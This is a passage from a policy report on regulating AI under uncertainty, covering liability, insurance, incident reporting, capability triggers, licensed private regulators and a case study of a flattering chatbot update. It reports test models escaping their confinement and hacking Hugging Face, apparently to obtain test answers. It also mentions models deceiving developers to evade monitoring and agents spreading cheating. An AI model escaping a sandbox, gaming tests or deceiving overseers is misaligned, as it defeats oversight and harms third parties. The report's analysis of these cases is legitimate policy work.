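Here the wrong transparency rule would make the evidence less reliable, and might not change the model's accuracy. A better rule would tell developers to leave the model's reasoning alone during training, but that could still make models less capable. Developers might one day get better results from models that reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, which a rule requiring legible reasoning would forbid. It is unclear how large the loss would be, but it would give developers a reason to resist the rule.

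### When the claim holds

A duty to use readable models can lower accuracy, as critics argue. The loss is likely to be large when there are many useful variables and plenty of data, and when the law demands a rule short enough for any customer to follow. It would make a chatbot unworkable. But the GDPR, the AI Act and American credit law do not impose this duty, so they are poor examples of regulation that lowers accuracy. That could change in Europe if courts accepted only a complete account of the model as an explanation.

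A readability rule might reduce accuracy in some cases, but with tabular data a company can measure the loss by training both kinds of model before it uses either. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for a high-stakes decision to report how accurate a readable model would be. The lender in the credit card study could then point to the extra defaults that a five-variable score would let through, though a regulator should also ask how well an additive model would do. The makers of COMPAS would have a harder time explaining why a court should prefer it to a three-line model that a defendant can read.

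## If behaviour cannot be predicted, what should a rule be built on?

A lender can measure what a readable model would cost because it knows what the model is for. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't do the same for behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Howell agrees with Kolt and colleagues that neither companies nor officials can reliably foresee how generative models will behave. But Howell wants governments to resist the rush to regulate and learn from experience, while Kolt and colleagues want them to be ready to step in before the harm has fully occurred.

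### Learning from harm or heading it off

In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), Howell argues against the idea that uncertainty about a new technology justifies strict control of its release. Drug regulators apply this principle when they require a company to test a medicine in the laboratory, and then on people under supervision, to show that it is safe enough to sell. The EU's AI Act likewise sorts applications by the risk that officials anticipate. Howell thinks this approach does not suit generative models, and accepts that some harm is inevitable while people learn what the technology does.

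Howell would instead write rules for specific applications and put more effort into compensating victims. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes Howell's suggestion of one or more insurance funds, possibly international, that would compensate people for unexpected harm. Howell also worries that officials who act early will copy the rules for the previous technology. In an article for AEI, Howell argues that European regulators treated broadband like the old telephone monopolies and so discouraged companies from building rival networks.

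Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic. Closing a border works best before the disease has crossed it, which is also when officials know least about it. The case for intervening can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. They suggest, for example, that officials tighten a safety standard as soon as interim tests reveal a dangerous ability. They also want rules that officials revise as they learn more, and measures that work on a large scale, including automated checks where there are too many systems for people to inspect.

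The case for acting before the cause is certain depends on how fast harm grows while officials wait. Suppose a fault has affected 100 people and officials need another eight weeks to be sure of the cause. If the fault affects 100 more people each week, waiting adds 800 people to the total. If the total doubles each week, waiting adds 25,500. A 3% chance that the total will double each week is therefore about as good a reason to act now as certainty that it will grow by 100 a week, provided that the precaution costs the same.

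Many chatbot harms probably grow in proportion to the number of users, because bad advice to one user does not cause bad advice to the next. Cheating among Vaid's agents, by contrast, spread from neighbour to neighbour and nearly tripled in three rounds. Kolt and colleagues treat the connections between systems as a central consideration. Their case for early action is much stronger for agents that share work, or for models that run infrastructure, than for a homework helper.

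### Collingridge's dilemma

Each side stresses one half of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. Governments can still steer a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects only become clear as people build the technology into products and spread it through the economy. That process also makes the technology harder to change.

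Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma often neglect his answer to it. He doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem and recommended choices whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. That meant keeping alternatives available, moving in small steps and avoiding projects with high fixed costs. He distrusted technologies such as nuclear power, which have long lead times, very large units and a dependence on specialised infrastructure.

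The results of this test are mixed for AI. Frontier models need enormous data centres, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can replace it quickly. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o after the update that made the model flatter users. No one can replace every copy of a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

The choice between Howell's approach and that of Kolt and colleagues depends on whether anyone can undo the harm, how fast it spreads, and how bad the worst case is. If a recipe chatbot starts recommending too much salt, its maker can correct it and compensate anyone who got ill, so learning from experience is reasonable. But if a downloadable model helped somebody make and release a contagious pathogen, no one could withdraw every copy of the model or undo the spread of the disease, and compensation would do little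 for the people who died.

Rules should also be judged by how easily they can be undone. Britain's red flag law required vehicles to have an escort on foot for 31 years, whereas an order that delays a release for 30 days and then lapses does limited damage if officials are wrong. Howell also argues, in AEI's *AI regulation increases certainty but for whom*, that early regulation closes off options people may need later. Collingridge would have recognised that concern, but it applies mainly to early rules that are hard to repeal.

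### Making companies pay for harm

Liability asks little foresight of officials. If a company must pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to take any precaution that satisfies

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

The legislature doesn't need to know any of these quantities, but the company needs some idea of them. The company cannot choose a specific safeguard against a behaviour it has never imagined, but it can still test more widely, release the product gradually and watch what happens.

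The incentive created by liability fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. It would therefore expect to save money by refusing a $300 million precaution that removed the danger entirely. Liability works worst for the largest disasters, and even a rich company can offer only money for deaths.

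Contracts also move losses away from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The cap has exceptions, such as some copyright claims, but a small business that relies on the model may have to bear most other losses itself.

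The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Unpredictability still matters in court, because the maker has a defence if it can prove that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. A second directive would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

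The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and liability for AI caused harms* points out that liability without fault can duplicate insurance people already have. A patient whose health insurance would pay for an injury may also pay for the manufacturer's liability insurance through higher prices. The extra cost is worthwhile only if the products become sufficiently safer.

### Why insurers are leaving

Insurance could make up for some of these weaknesses, because an insurer has money to pay victims and a reason to make its customers careful. Fire insurers founded America's National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of many local building laws. Howell hopes insurance can play a larger part in managing AI.

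So far, insurers have mostly been preparing to withdraw cover for AI. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover over an accusation alone. Most older policies still cover AI because they do not mention it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. The main effect may therefore come when customers renew.

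Insurers have reason to fear losses that arrive together. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, they will average $100 million a year in total and nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million. An insurer that charges each business $15,000 a year collects $150 million, which is enough to pay the claims. Now suppose all 10,000 rely on one model and fail only when it fails. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but typically 99 years in 100 have no claims and one has $10 billion in claims, which is about 67 years of premiums.

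Insurers also can't see how their customers use AI, and past claims are little help in setting a price. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about 800 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI policies, but with limits of only about $25 million to $50 million per customer.

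This is a problem for Howell's argument because insurance was one of Knight's examples of risk. If generative models really present uncertainty rather than risk, insurers lack the numbers they need to set a premium. A public compensation fund could still pay victims without accurate prices, but if it charged careful and careless developers the same, neither would have much reason to improve. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) similarly distinguishes lawsuits, which compensate and deter, from no-fault schemes, which aim to compensate quickly.

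Trout (2024) notes that governments have traditionally acted as insurers of last resort for uninsurable losses, as the United States does for terrorism. CSIS recommends preparing a similar arrangement for AI, with developers and insurers paying for the first layers of any loss so that they still have money at stake.

CSIS reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears of a crisis are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a market for cyber insurance eventually developed. But that market took about 20 years to develop, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied it, found that insurers competed much more on price and breadth of cover than on making customers secure. An AI insurance market might therefore develop late and still do little to prevent harm.

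### Reports of what went wrong

Insurers and officials both need records of past failures. In American aviation, NASA has run a reporting system for the regulator since 1976. Pilots and controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year about near misses, which they can recognise without having predicted them. NASA removes the names, and people who report get some protection from punishment.

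Lawmakers still need some foresight to decide what counts as an AI incident. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Illinois's law allows 72 hours. SB 53's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths or injuries that follow a loss of control or the theft of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

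The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

An incident in July 2026 shows why the wording matters. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models whose safeguards were switched off. According to CSIS, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software confining them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role five days later. Nobody died or was injured, so California's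 definition probably did not cover the incident unless the escape counted as deceiving OpenAI. The European code's category of security breaches fits it much better.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) regard the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it produces the evidence later laws will need. They also say California must make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

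The public has seen little of that evidence so far. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records law, and the first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. The summary will be anonymous, so readers will not learn which models were involved, and companies can redact what they consider trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Confidentiality may encourage companies to report frankly, as it does for pilots. But many pilots can report the same fault, while a handful of companies control most of the records about frontier models.

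Reporting therefore depends on someone inside the company being willing to talk. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group it covers, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. It specially protects employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might have to rely on weaker general laws. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, which helps when the fault is visible from outside.

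### Duties that begin with a test result

A law can also impose duties on a developer when its model has a particular ability. If a model can break into a hardened network without help, for instance, its developer might have to restrict access until safeguards are in place. Officials don't need to predict when a model will gain that ability, but they need to name it, choose a test for it and make sure testers try hard enough to elicit it.

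Rule-makers also have to set the trigger below the level they consider dangerous, because safeguards take time. Suppose the danger starts when a model can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and developers need six months to prepare. The trigger should be about 24 hours if the length of task that models can handle doubles every eight months, and about 17 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI revised its estimate from the first rate to the second in three months, so a trigger based on the first rate in November 2025 would have been too high by February 2026.

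So far, companies have set most of these triggers themselves. OpenAI used its own "Critical" category when it delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic abilities, but it does not set any. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), written in November, criticises California law for setting no standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

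Letting the company set the threshold helps because its engineers know the model and can update a test within weeks. But the company loses money whenever it triggers its own rule. If the law required the company to act on its published threshold, and an outsider repeated the test, the company at least could not quietly raise the threshold after seeing the result.

### Broad standards and laws that officials can revise

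A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a detailed rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a broad standard. The standard also covers fog, ice and vehicles invented after it was written. The duty of reasonable care in the Air Canada case was a broad standard. Kolt and colleagues think such standards may suit AI better than detailed rules.

But a standard postpones the difficult decision until somebody has to judge a particular case. Drivers have a fair idea of what a safe speed is because they and the courts have had a century of practice. CSIS reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute found no settled view in Britain of what reasonable care requires for AI. A large developer can hire lawyers to estimate what is required and can absorb the cost if they are wrong. But a vague standard can block applications just as a ban can, because a start-up may drop a useful product if nobody can tell it how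 much care is enough.

SB 53 is meant to reduce this uncertainty by requiring each large developer to write down how it will manage catastrophic risks and then follow that plan. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Howell's criticism of risk management also came from AEI, but the two positions are compatible, because a duty to disclose does not require officials to know which precaution is best.

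Legislators can also write detailed rules and make them easy to change, as they did with the FDA's change control plans and the AI Act's compute threshold. This helps only if someone uses the power to change them, and the European Commission has not moved the AI Act's threshold.

Laws that are easy to revise can also be hard to plan around. The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, six days before. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, which gave an advantage to those that had bet on a delay. If this happens often, companies will learn to lobby for a delay before they start to comply.

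Lobbying is a risk at every revision because large companies can afford to take part in all of them. It is also a risk when legislators write the original law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by the technology industry. Officials would find it harder to give in to lobbyists privately if they had to publish the evidence behind each change and explain every decision to keep or change a number.

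A sandbox is a more limited kind of flexibility, in which a regulator relaxes particular rules for one company and watches the results. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone. By the 3/n rule, 250 renewals without a mistake would rule out error rates above about 1.2%. That is useful, but a lower error rate could still be a serious problem once thousands of patients use the service. However, the state can stop the experiment, and it learns more than it would under a ban, with less risk than under a general permission.

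### Licensed private regulators

Governments may lack the staff to keep up with any of these designs. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a new industry of private regulators. A government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI approves. It would then license private regulators that could show they achieve this outcome, and require every bank to buy the services of one. The regulators would choose the methods. One might connect its own software to a bank's systems and test samples of transactions automatically.

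Hadfield and Clark think their scheme would solve two problems. Legislatures cannot write good technical requirements fast enough, and industry bodies that can write them have no democratic authority to decide, for instance, how much unfairness is acceptable. Elected governments would keep that decision, and competition would reward whoever found cheaper and better ways to carry it out.

The design depends less on predicting causes, because a rising fraud rate shows up whatever caused it. Somebody must still choose the outcome and find a way to measure it, which is straightforward for fraud but much harder for a chatbot's influence on its users' judgement.

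Competition could also weaken regulation, because a company that can choose its regulator may prefer a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to audit the private regulators and withdraw licences, so the government still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad regulator. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the model will not work in all circumstances.

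American states are now trying weaker versions of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. A 2026 Connecticut law allows up to five licensed verifiers in a pilot from July 2027, and the University of Connecticut must recommend whether to make it permanent. California's SB 813 also creates credentialed auditors, and Moses notes that a company's audit will be relevant to its liability but won't settle it. Neither law requires companies to hire a verifier, which is the scheme's central requirement, so the companies that most need checking can opt out.

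A bill in Ohio goes further in rewarding companies that take part. A verified company would be presumed not liable for harms in the category that the verifier had checked, unless the victim proved serious misconduct such as hiding a known risk. CSIS calls the bill the best model for a mature law, but its research was sponsored by Fathom, the group that developed this kind of verifier. The presumption is a poor fit for emergent behaviour. If a verified therapy chatbot injured a patient through behaviour that neither the company nor the verifier had noticed, there would be no misconduct to prove and the patient would probably get nothing.

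### A flattering chatbot under three designs

OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is a useful test of these proposals because nobody intended the flattery. Under each of three designs, different people would notice the problem and be able to act on it.

| Design | Who would notice | How soon | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A user who followed bad advice and was harmed | Probably months later | A court, by awarding damages |
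| Incident reports under SB 53 | OpenAI | Two days, as actually happened | OpenAI; officials would probably receive no report |
| A licensed private regulator | The regulator, by sampling conversations | Perhaps on the first day | The regulator, if its licence let it order a return to the old version |

A lawsuit would be a suitable remedy for someone who stopped taking medicine because ChatGPT praised the idea. It would not help millions of people who became slightly more confident in a bad plan, because none of them could prove a loss large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. The risk of a lawsuit might still have persuaded OpenAI to listen to the testers who felt that something was off.

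SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because flattery by itself falls far short of a catastrophe. A broader rule could require a report whenever a company withdraws an update because of how the model behaved. That would cover faults nobody had listed, but it would also give a company a reason to leave a bad update in place. Officials could reduce that temptation by counting a quick withdrawal in the company's favour.

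The private regulator would have the best chance of acting quickly. Suppose it checks 1,000 conversations a day and normally finds flattery in about 50. Chance alone would rarely take the count above 70, so if the new version doubled the rate to about 100, the regulator would see it on the first day. But it would need access to private conversations and a measure of flattery that it had chosen beforehand. It would also miss rarer faults. If dangerous medical advice rose from 1 to 2 in every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none before or after the change.

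OpenAI withdrew the update largely because users complained. A subtler version might have pleased them and raised the company's ratings without leading to a lawsuit or a reportable incident. Detecting it would have required measuring whether the advice was good, separately from whether people liked it.
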